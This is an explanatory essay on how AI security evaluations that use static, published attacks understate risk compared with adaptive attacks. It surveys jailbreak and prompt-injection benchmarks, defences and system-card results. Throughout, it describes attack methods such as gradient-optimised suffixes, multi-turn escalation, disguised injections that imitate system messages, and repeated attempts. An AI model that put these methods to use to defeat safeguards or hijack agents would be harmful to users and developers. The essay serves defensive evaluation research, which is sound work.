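# Fighting the last war in AI security evaluations and threat modeling

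## What does it mean for a security test to fight the last war?

Developers test the security of an AI system by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. The result depends heavily on which attacks they choose. Meta SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and other data it reads. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a public test, succeeded against it only 2% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then searched for attacks against this particular model in the same test environment, and succeeded 96% of the time.

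Both tests used the same model and differed only in their attacks. The old complaint that generals always fight the last war describes the first test's weakness fairly well.

### The saying

No one person coined the phrase. O'Toole (2026), in *Proverb Origin*, traces it to November 1919, when Robert Blatchford wrote of the ordinary statesman or military man that "he always prepares for the last war", and lists more than a dozen variants from the next two decades. The usual example, which Haeghebaert (2020) also gives, is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts France built along its German border, which the German army largely went around in 1940. Other professions soon borrowed the phrase. Barry Popik's *“Generals always fight the last war”* quotes a 1941 review in a bankers' magazine, whose subject complained that the banking system sets up protection only against past experiences.

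The charge that security tests fight the last war has two parts: testers build their tests from published attacks, and resistance to those attacks is poor evidence of resistance to the next ones. Either part could be wrong in a given case. American Heritage's *Fighting The Last War, and the Next One* points out that preparing for the last war is sensible while technology stands still, and that in the long age of black powder and sail, the lessons of one war mostly applied to the next and opponents like Napoleon were rare. Naval Gazing's *Fighting the Last War* (2025) objects that the saying is unfair to generals, who have argued since the 1880s about how the next war will differ. It can be unfair to testers too, since a tester may know that attackers will invent something new and still publish a score that covers only the attacks invented so far.

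### The parts of a security test

Every security test relies on a threat model, a statement of what the defender wants to protect, from whom, and what access, knowledge and resources the attacker has. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) sort the assumptions about the attacker into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without a threat model a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For an AI assistant that handles email, the defender's goal might be to protect the user's mailbox from strangers who can send messages to it but cannot log in or alter the model. Carlini and colleagues would also assume that the strangers know how the defence works. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that the defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a key, but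 should assume that the design will leak.

An attack class is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness in the same general way, and each attack in it is an instance. For example, a harmful request in Morse code and the same request in a simple cipher are instances of one class, because both rely on the model's ability to read forms of writing that its safety training did not cover. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), maintains a taxonomy of attack classes for machine learning, arranged by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

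Two broad families of attack on language models recur in the literature, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in data that the system will read, and the user is often the victim. (NIST uses the term more broadly, to include "direct" prompt injection, where the instructions come from the user. Nasr and colleagues reserve it for the third-party kind.) *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, explains the underlying flaw. Systems built on language models generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single input, so an attacker who controls some of the data can try to pass it off as an instruction.

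A test suite is a fixed collection of attacks and tasks on which testers score systems. AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives an honest task to an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools. While working, the agent encounters data containing an attack that directs it to a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes that task, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. CAISI notes that this rate gives the same weight to sending a stranger a harmless email as to running a stranger's program on the user's computer.

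In a static test, the testers choose the attacks beforehand and do not change them in response to the system. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, observes how the system responds, keeps what came closest and tries again. Either a person or a program can run this loop. Generating new text does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Some published algorithms generate new attack strings for each model, but a tester who runs one on its default settings is still using a tool tuned against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a tool may fail against a new defence for reasons that have little to do with the defence's strength.

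Network defenders distinguish between signature-based and anomaly-based detection. Signature-based detection matches events against descriptions of known attacks. NIST's glossary defines a signature as a recognisable pattern associated with an attack, such as a string of bytes in a virus. Anomaly-based detection learns a profile of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. It can in principle catch an attack that nobody has described, but it also flags harmless events that are unusual. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. An AI system that has only learned to refuse the contents of a test suite is in practice a signature-based detector, however sophisticated its model.

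The attacks that signatures miss include zero-day attacks, which the defender did not know about when building the defence. NIST's glossary defines a *zero day attack* more narrowly, as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. That definition suits conventional programs better than language models, where a vulnerability may not come from a faulty line of code.

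### Average success and the best available attack

Write p(a) for the probability that an attack a succeeds against a given system. A static suite holds a fixed list of attacks, a₁ to aₙ, and its attack success rate is an estimate of their average:

A = [p(a₁) + p(a₂) + … + p(aₙ)] / n

An attacker has no reason to pick from this list at random, or to pick from it at all. Let T be the set of all attacks that an adversary could find and carry out under the threat model. Security depends on the best of them:

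M = the largest value of p(a) for any attack a in T

If every attack in the suite belongs to T, A cannot be larger than M, but it can be far smaller. A high average therefore proves that a system is weak, but M could be almost anything when the average is low.

A and M can differ widely. Suppose a company tests its email assistant on 100 attacks, 20 from each of five classes, and the assistant blocks them all, so A is 0%. An attacker with no more access than the threat model allows then finds a sixth class, whose attacks succeed 80% of the time. M is therefore at least 80%, and it already was when the company ran the test.

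A bigger suite of the same kind would not have helped. Blocking 100 out of 100 attacks shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%, and blocking 1,000 out of 1,000 shows that it is below about 0.3%, but these limits hold only for attacks drawn at random from the same five classes. Even after the company learns of the sixth class and starts testing for it, the average can understate the risk. If the testers add one instance to the original 100 attacks, the expected success rate is 0.8%. If they add 20, it is about 13%, while an attacker who uses only the sixth class still succeeds four times in five.

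Reporting the most successful attack in the suite is better than reporting the average, but it leaves out attacks adapted to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the most successful attack, and still finds that defences that stop most static attacks can let through up to half of adaptive ones. In the example, the most successful of the 100 attacks also scores zero.

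Random sampling is a poor way to look for M. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an adversary who searches for the failure deliberately does not face those odds. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a similar correction in privacy research. Early studies measured how well, on average, an attacker could tell whether a given record was in a model's training data, and this underestimated the risk. Later studies targeted unusual records, which are the most exposed.

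One standard measure of robustness in Carlini and colleagues' paper is stricter than M. It takes the worst result the attacker can cause on each input, then averages over the inputs. The order of these steps matters. Suppose a suite contains equal numbers of banking and travel tasks, and one attack works on every banking task but no travel task, while another does the reverse. The best single attack succeeds on 50% of the tasks, but an attacker who can see each task and choose the attack accordingly succeeds on all of them.

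Nobody can compute M exactly for a real system, because T is too large to search. Any attack that works gives a lower bound on M, but a search that finds no attack doesn't show that none exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that it is useful only if the evaluators tried hard to break the defense.

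The standard becomes useless if it is too severe. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. If T contained every conceivable prompt, hardly any current model would pass, and M would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. This is why the attacker's resources belong in the threat model, and why T contains only the attacks that an adversary could find. How many resources to assume is a matter of judgement. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a great deal of computing power, and would not call a defence computationally secure if a cluster of processors could overcome it in a day. NIST sees value in tests that only raise the effort of an attack beyond what most would-be attackers will put in. Both positions are reasonable, but they can lead to different verdicts on the same system,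 and readers can't tell which one applies to a score unless it is reported with the resources assumed.

### Kinds of new attack

Attacks can be new to very different degrees, and a defence that copes with one sort of novelty may have no answer to another.

The mildest kind is the reworded attack, which uses a known method against a known weakness, but in new wording. A filter that looks for exact phrases will miss it. A trained model may do much better because it can learn what the phrases have in common, and there are signs that the leading models have done so. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that encoding an old request, splitting it up or wrapping it in a template now seldom works on those two models, but attacks that adjust their framing to the model's replies still work.

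A recombined attack joins known techniques in a way the defender has not seen. NIST lists several ways to conceal a prompt injection, including placing it in an invisible part of a page, encoding it, and spreading it over several pages that the model visits in turn. A test suite may include each of these separately but no attack that uses all three. Combinations are hard to cover because twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, even ignoring order. An attacker may need only recombination and careful adaptation. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences and say they proposed no fundamentally new attack to do it.

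A new attack class exploits a weakness that no known class uses, and it succeeds because some assumption in the threat model was false. For example, a developer may assume that the attacker is the person at the keyboard. Prompt injection violates that assumption, because an attacker can write a web page that the system will read without ever using the system themselves. A test suite built on the developer's assumption contains no prompt injection attacks. An old suite will still lack them after the class becomes public, and *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published papers into runnable attacks, reports that small or stale suites hide blind spots for this reason.

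Often nobody has written the false assumption down. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary prose and assume it will also refuse them in every cipher it can read. Anyone with ordinary user access can send an encoded request. The sixth class in the invented example was of this type, because it was inside T all along but the testers had not thought of it.

If the attacker breaks a written assumption, the attack lies outside T, and M does not count it either. Carlini and colleagues hold that such an attack does not break the defence. Suppose its developers claimed only that it withstands changes to an image below a certain size, by a certain measure. An attacker who succeeds with a change that is small by a different measure has not refuted that claim, and has shown only that the defence may be of limited use in practice. This is a fair rule for settling disputes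 between researchers, but it is less help to a user whose mailbox an attacker has emptied, because the user's assistant may have fully met its specification. Searching harder within T will not expose this kind of fault, because the error is in the threat model itself, which the defender has to correct.

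## How do published attacks end up in the test suites?

Inventing attacks is slow, so testers usually start from published ones. One of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), went from research paper to ready-made test material in nine months.

Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023. The method adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps altering the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to help choose the alterations. The same paper introduced AdvBench, a list of harmful requests to try the attack on. In February 2024, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) put three versions of GCG into a public test suite and trained a model to resist it. In April, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) released a store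 of strings that GCG had found and suggested that developers train on them, so from then on a developer could train against GCG and report a score on it without running it.

### What the first suites took in

HarmBench took 18 attack methods from 12 papers. They range from optimised strings to jailbreaks written by people, and each produces a prompt that a tester can send and score automatically. To be included, a method had to be described publicly in enough detail for others to run it. It helped if the method needed little compute, though GCG needed a lot. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a high-end processor to produce a single GCG test case for a small model, and Chao and colleagues counted about 256,000 GCG queries per harmful request.

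GCG also needs gradients, which the developers of closed models don't reveal. Chao and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 with strings that GCG had found on Vicuna, an open model, and these succeeded 4% of the time. This test is easy to repeat, but it only measures how well strings made for Vicuna work on GPT-4.

Scoring also affects which attacks enter a suite. Nobody can read thousands of answers by hand, so a suite will tend to favour attacks whose success a program can recognise. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human experts on 300 answers. A judge that looked for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best judge, a language model, agreed 91% of the time. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the model, and the judge then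 counts the attack as a failure.

Mazeika and colleagues then used their own suite to build a defence. They trained a model on a pool of GCG attacks, which they kept updating as the model changed. GCG succeeded against this model 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most robust model. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model writes and refines the jailbreak. HarmBench bars attackers and defenders from tuning on 410 of its 510 harmful requests, but it doesn't restrict which attack methods they train on. A developer can therefore train on GCG and report a score on GCG, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

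JailbreakBench started with four attacks: GCG, PAIR, a method based on random search, and AIM, the most popular template on a website where people shared jailbreaks. AIM succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was so popular. A suite containing only AIM would have given GPT-4 a perfect score, even though the random-search attack succeeded against it 78% of the time.

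The suites' designers knew the danger. Chao and colleagues accept adaptive attacks and say that a proper test of a defence should use them. But when they compared defences, they reused strings found on the undefended models, and called this "possibly the simplest type of evaluation". *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues more emphatically that a static benchmark would be of limited use against prompt injection, since it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. AgentDojo is instead an environment to which researchers can add an attack by writing one function.

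An environment still needs attacks to start with. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four ways of wording the injected instruction, two of them from earlier work. The most effective was their own, which tells the agent it must do the malicious task before the user's. Anyone who wants a score can run the attacks that come with the software, as in the test that Meta SecAlign passed easily. Nasr and colleagues broke the same model by using AgentDojo as its designers intended.

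Later suites reuse material from earlier ones. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. AgentDojo began in June 2024 with 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses the same four simulated workplaces to compare 13 models from six providers. Reuse saves work and keeps results comparable, but it can preserve old omissions. For example, AgentDojo's first version had no scenario in which a user gives the agent several tasks in a row, so it could not test an injection designed to take effect only in a later task with more useful tools.

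### How long the path takes

GCG entered jailbreak test suites quickly because it fits their format, a list of requests with a prompt for each. Attacks that need a different format have tended to take longer.

Greshake and colleagues described indirect (third-party) prompt injection in February 2023. The AgentDojo benchmark followed 16 months later, after simpler ones such as InjecAgent, which gives the model a single poisoned tool output and does not test whether the agent can plan and finish a whole task. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers described Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that begins with harmless questions and escalates. Li and colleagues released a collection of human-written multi-turn jailbreaks that August. Also in April 2024, Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a model's long context with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful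 requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) includes a related attack that uses only a few invented exchanges.

| Attack class | Early public description | Arrival in test suites |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 (Greshake and colleagues) | March 2024 (InjecAgent); June 2024 (AgentDojo) |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | April 2024 (Crescendo) | August 2024 (Li and colleagues' collection); 2026 (Jailbreak Foundry) |
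| Long-context jailbreaks | April 2024 (many-shot jailbreaking) | July 2026 (AI Security Leaderboard, short form only) |

The dates are approximate, since people disagree about what counts as a first description or a standard suite. The reasons for the delay are partly practical. Debenedetti and colleagues had to build AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with about 70 tools, before they could test an injection realistically. A multi-turn attack needs an attacker who can reply, and a very long prompt costs more to run each time.

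### Two attempts to keep up

AI could remove the delay if labour were its main cause. *Jailbreak Foundry* automates turning papers into tests. One AI agent reads the paper and writes a specification of the attack, copying any prompt templates word for word. A second agent writes the code. A third checks the code against the specification line by line and returns it for correction, up to a fixed number of rounds. The system then runs the attack under the paper's conditions and compares its success rate with the one the paper reports. If the copy falls short by more than ten percentage points, another agent looks for the cause and makes one more attempt.

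The process takes 28 minutes on average. It reproduced 30 attacks published between October 2023 and December 2025. Their success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, in either direction. Including recent attacks mattered because TAP, which was already in HarmBench, never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while an attack from October 2025 succeeded 94% of the time. Another attack from 2025 also never succeeded, so age does not fully explain the difference.

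Jailbreak Foundry can only cover attacks that somebody has written up. Its current version is limited to text-only attacks that don't need access to the model's internals, from papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The last condition gives the system a published score to compare its copy with, but it also rewards researchers for testing new attacks on old suites. In a trial with five attacks, copies made from the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 86.3% for copies made with the original code. An attack whose inventors withheld their code may therefore enter the suite in a weakened form, and a model that resists the copy might not resist the original. A paper or its code could also contain a prompt injection aimed at the agents that read it, which the project lists as a problem for future work.

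The AI Security Leaderboard, run by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws ideas from published attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote new versions of most of them. They expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, as OpenAI seems to have done with AIM. The techniques, such as a fictional setting, a false claim of authority or an encoding, combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together.

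Timm and colleagues were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as biological weapons or hacking. Among the random combinations, they found 63 that worked against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the expert's, they found 385 and 231. They found none in either set against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two weaker models were most vulnerable to both sets in nearly the same places, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert had made attacks on the same weak points more effective rather than finding different ones. They may be right, but both sets used the same 67 techniques, so neither could have exposed a weakness that none of those techniques exploits.

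The leaderboard excludes every attack that searches against the live target, because such a search has to be rerun for each model. That is practical for a few prompts but too expensive for thousands of combinations and hundreds of harmful requests. Timm and colleagues plan to add these attacks later, and they concede that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, where a search can be particularly effective. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models with a clean record. Timm and colleagues rightly present the leaderboard as only a minimum standard, which a model can meet and still be insecure.

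### Why testers go back to known attacks

The best argument for a fixed suite is that scores from different laboratories can barely be compared without one. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different ways of testing in earlier papers, and showed that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's answer, could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Adaptive attacks make comparison even harder. If two developers each search for the best attack on their own model, the one who searches less will report the better score. A fixed suite gives everyone the same attacks, and rerunning it can show whether an old weakness has returned.

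Reusing published attacks also helps with reproducibility. Rando and colleagues note that companies update closed models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. If the attack is a stored string, at least the attack stays the same. A skilled human's attacks are much harder to repeat, but Rando and colleagues report that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst cases, often through long conversations and social engineering. The attacks that are hardest to standardise may therefore be among the most important to test.

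Researchers can also leave attacks out of a test to make the comparison fair. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan et al., 2024) argues that jailbreak benchmarks typically rely on existing methods and so cannot measure robustness accurately. It combines the best parts of existing attacks into stronger ones, but for fairness it excludes attacks that use rare languages or unusual lettering, because some models can't read them. This is reasonable for ranking attack methods. But a model that reads more languages can be attacked in more ways, and a test that excludes those languages will miss the difference.

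Compliance also favours well-known test suites, because an auditor needs items that can be checked in the same way for every company. A score on such a suite meets this need much better than an account of how hard someone tried to break the system. The lists behind these checks can include an attack class only after somebody has thought of it, and usually only after somebody has carried it out. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, draws on real incidents and on demonstrations by security researchers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models, which practitioners compile from the dangers they know. These lists are still useful, since forgetting a known danger is a common and avoidable mistake.

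Recent and memorable attacks get the most attention. AIM probably stopped working because it was famous, while less famous attacks on the same models continued to succeed. Developers also change their procedures after incidents of their own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter controls on training and testing that the company introduced after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to fix the weaknesses the incident had exposed. Leaving them unfixed would have been negligent, but one incident shows only some of what could go wrong, and the effort that follows goes to whichever weaknesses happened to be exposed first.

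### What a recent system card reports

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, and the tests in it show how far developers have adopted academic test suites. OpenAI has used StrongReject, an academic benchmark that it describes on its evaluations hub as testing resistance to "common attacks from the literature". But the jailbreak results in the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, come from OpenAI's own tests.

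One of these is still a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI had attacker models, including GPT-Red, write prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, then measured how often Astra refused them. The earlier models did worse on this test, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to beat them. The gap is a poor measure of progress because attacks selected for success against one model will usually do worse against another, even if the second is no more robust overall. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI assembled that set in the same way, part of the difference comes from how it chose the attacks.

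As a precaution against testing on its own training material, OpenAI took half of the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. This guards against the loophole in HarmBench's rules, although the prompts are still attacks on Astra's predecessors. According to the card, OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning that nearly all the attacks now fail and the tests no longer distinguish between models.

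Another test in the card uses attackers that talk with Astra over several turns and adapt to its answers. OpenAI gives them a set number of attempts and counts Astra as successful only if it withstands every one. This comes closer to measuring how Astra holds up against the best available attack than an average over stored prompts does. The result depends on how good the attackers are and how many attempts they get.

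## How far do scores on known attacks overstate protection?

One way to measure the overstatement is to attack the same system first with published attacks and then with attacks developed against it. In January 2025, CAISI published experiments that did this with an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. The model was among the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks, and it was much more robust to previously tested attacks than the version it replaced.

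Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office workspace, then tested the attacks on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments. Because they worked on tasks they were not developed on, they seem to have exploited something about the model itself rather than the wording of a particular task.

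CAISI also measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the same attack may fail once and succeed later. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80%, so the agent must have resisted some attacks every time or nearly every time. Repetition makes the most difference to attacks that seldom work. An attack with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. A test that allows one attempt per scenario can therefore understate the risk even from an old attack.

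### Twelve defences, tested again

CAISI studied one model without any added defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. RPO adds an optimised piece of text that makes the model more likely to refuse jailbreaks.
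- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming data, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of prompt injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request probably didn't cause it.

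Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internals, as GCG does. A reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that learns from the scores its attempts receive. A search-based attacker keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model write variations on them. The human attackers were more than 500 people who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attackers they thought most likely to work.

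The table gives their results for the search-based attacker on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Each cell shows the success rate of one static attack template supplied with AgentDojo, followed by that of the search. Meta SecAlign has its own column because it is a complete model, to which a developer can add other defences.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
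| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

(The 2% usually quoted for Meta SecAlign is its developers' own figure. The static template did slightly better on these 80 scenarios.)

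The static template has a 0% success rate against half of the 24 combinations, but the search succeeds against those same combinations at rates from 47% to 89%. A static score of 0% is therefore very little help in predicting how a system will do against the search. On GPT-5 Mini, the static test could not show whether a defence was present, because the template also failed against the undefended model.

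The four defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on other benchmarks did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do a different task from the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

PIGuard withstood attacks better than the other filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would stay as robust if developers adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms.

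The table overstates the effect of adaptation because the static template gets one attempt per scenario, while the search gets up to 800 and needs only one success. Some of the difference therefore comes from making more attempts, as in CAISI's repeated attempts. CAISI's rise from 11% to 81% is better evidence of the effect of adaptation, because the testers finished their attacks before trying them on the held-back tasks.

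Even the search succeeded in only 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and human competitors attempted, while at least one competitor succeeded in every one. Much of the human advantage may have come from the number of people trying, since hundreds might attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. But a deployed system also faces many attackers, and concluding from a failed search that the system was secure would have been wrong in roughly nine of these scenarios.

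### Why training on known attacks failed

The developers of the three training defences hoped that a model trained on varied attacks would learn to resist attacks in general. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning attacker usually got past such defences by imitating messages from the system. The models had apparently learned what the attacks in their training data looked like, but still obeyed an instruction that looked different.

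This kind of gap is normally tolerable in machine learning. A program that sorts holiday photographs is useful even if it gets 2% of them wrong, since its users don't look for photographs it can't handle. An attacker, however, searches for the inputs that a defense can't handle. Public collections of attacks are also small, which makes it easy for a model to fit them too closely.

Research on image classifiers had already produced the same result, with models trained on precomputed attacks quickly failing against adaptive ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, training gave meaningful robustness only when it optimised new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against the kind of attack used in training. HarmBench's own model, which was trained on a constantly updated pool of GCG attacks, fits this pattern because it resisted GCG much better than it resisted PAIR and TAP.

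Attacks generated by an adaptive attacker can also be too similar to one another. In June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* described training a small model on attacks from a reinforcement learning attacker that had found two working templates and mostly reused them. After training, the model did better on average against attacks it had not seen, but the success rate of one family of unseen attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a search-based attacker still succeeded 40% of the time.

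The researchers then rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success. The search had succeeded 50% of the time against a model trained only on static attacks, but it succeeded 17.5% of the time against one trained on the more varied attacks. The rate fell to 7.5% when they also trained the model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's request. Training on attacks can therefore help considerably, but the kind of variety matters, and thousands of rewordings of the same trick may add little.

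### A smaller gap in June 2026

The same study compared static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, drawn from the same four groups, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful of five families of static attack succeeded against PIGuard 5.7% of the time, while the search-based attack succeeded 50% of the time. The corresponding figures were 6% and 30% for MELON, and 4.5% and 25% for Meta SecAlign's training method. The success rate of the best attack on each defence, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

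These gaps are smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, and they are hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose their test cases. They ran the static attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40. They chose those 40 because at least one simple static attack had already succeeded on them when the model had no defence. Such cases are easier to attack than average, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of adaptation.

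The adaptive attacks also appear to have been fairly weak. At least one simple attack had succeeded on each of the 40 cases, but the best adaptive attack succeeded on only 57.5% of them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. It had 200 queries per case, a quarter of the number that Nasr and colleagues allowed. A stronger attacker might well have done better than 50% against PIGuard. For the same reason, it is too early to rely on the study's own defence, RETA, which kept all six adaptive attacks below 10%.

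### What the system cards of late 2026 show

Developers have begun to publish both kinds of score. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", citing Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic first reports results on a fixed benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections, which the security company Gray Swan selected from the public competitions described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). An attacker using these attacks has a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15.

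Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. A newer version of this attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The fixed benchmark uses different scenarios and covers other kinds of work, so the difference between its 1% and this 57% can't be attributed to adaptation alone. Comparing the two versions of the attacker is fairer, because both faced the same models on the same 40 scenarios. The last column adds probes, which inspect incoming data for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

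| Model (with extended reasoning) | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Changing the attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but came last against the stronger one. A customer choosing between these two models based on the earlier scores would have picked the one that did worse against the stronger attacker.

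Nobody had trained either attacker against the newest models. Gray Swan trained the earlier version against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker optimised directly against Fable 5.1 might do better still. All of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system hands a request to Opus 4.8 when a safety filter for hacking flags it, and Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the more dangerous requests. Users are in any case exposed to the whole system, including Opus 4.8.

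Newer models have clearly improved in some settings. In tests where the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker optimised on the test cases succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts, once in each of two of the 14 scenarios. Seven months earlier, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but an improvement that large is probably real. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts. Because the stronger attacker later succeeded against newer models, that result may have been due as much to a weak attacker as to a resistant model. The September figures will also become outdated, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude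 Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

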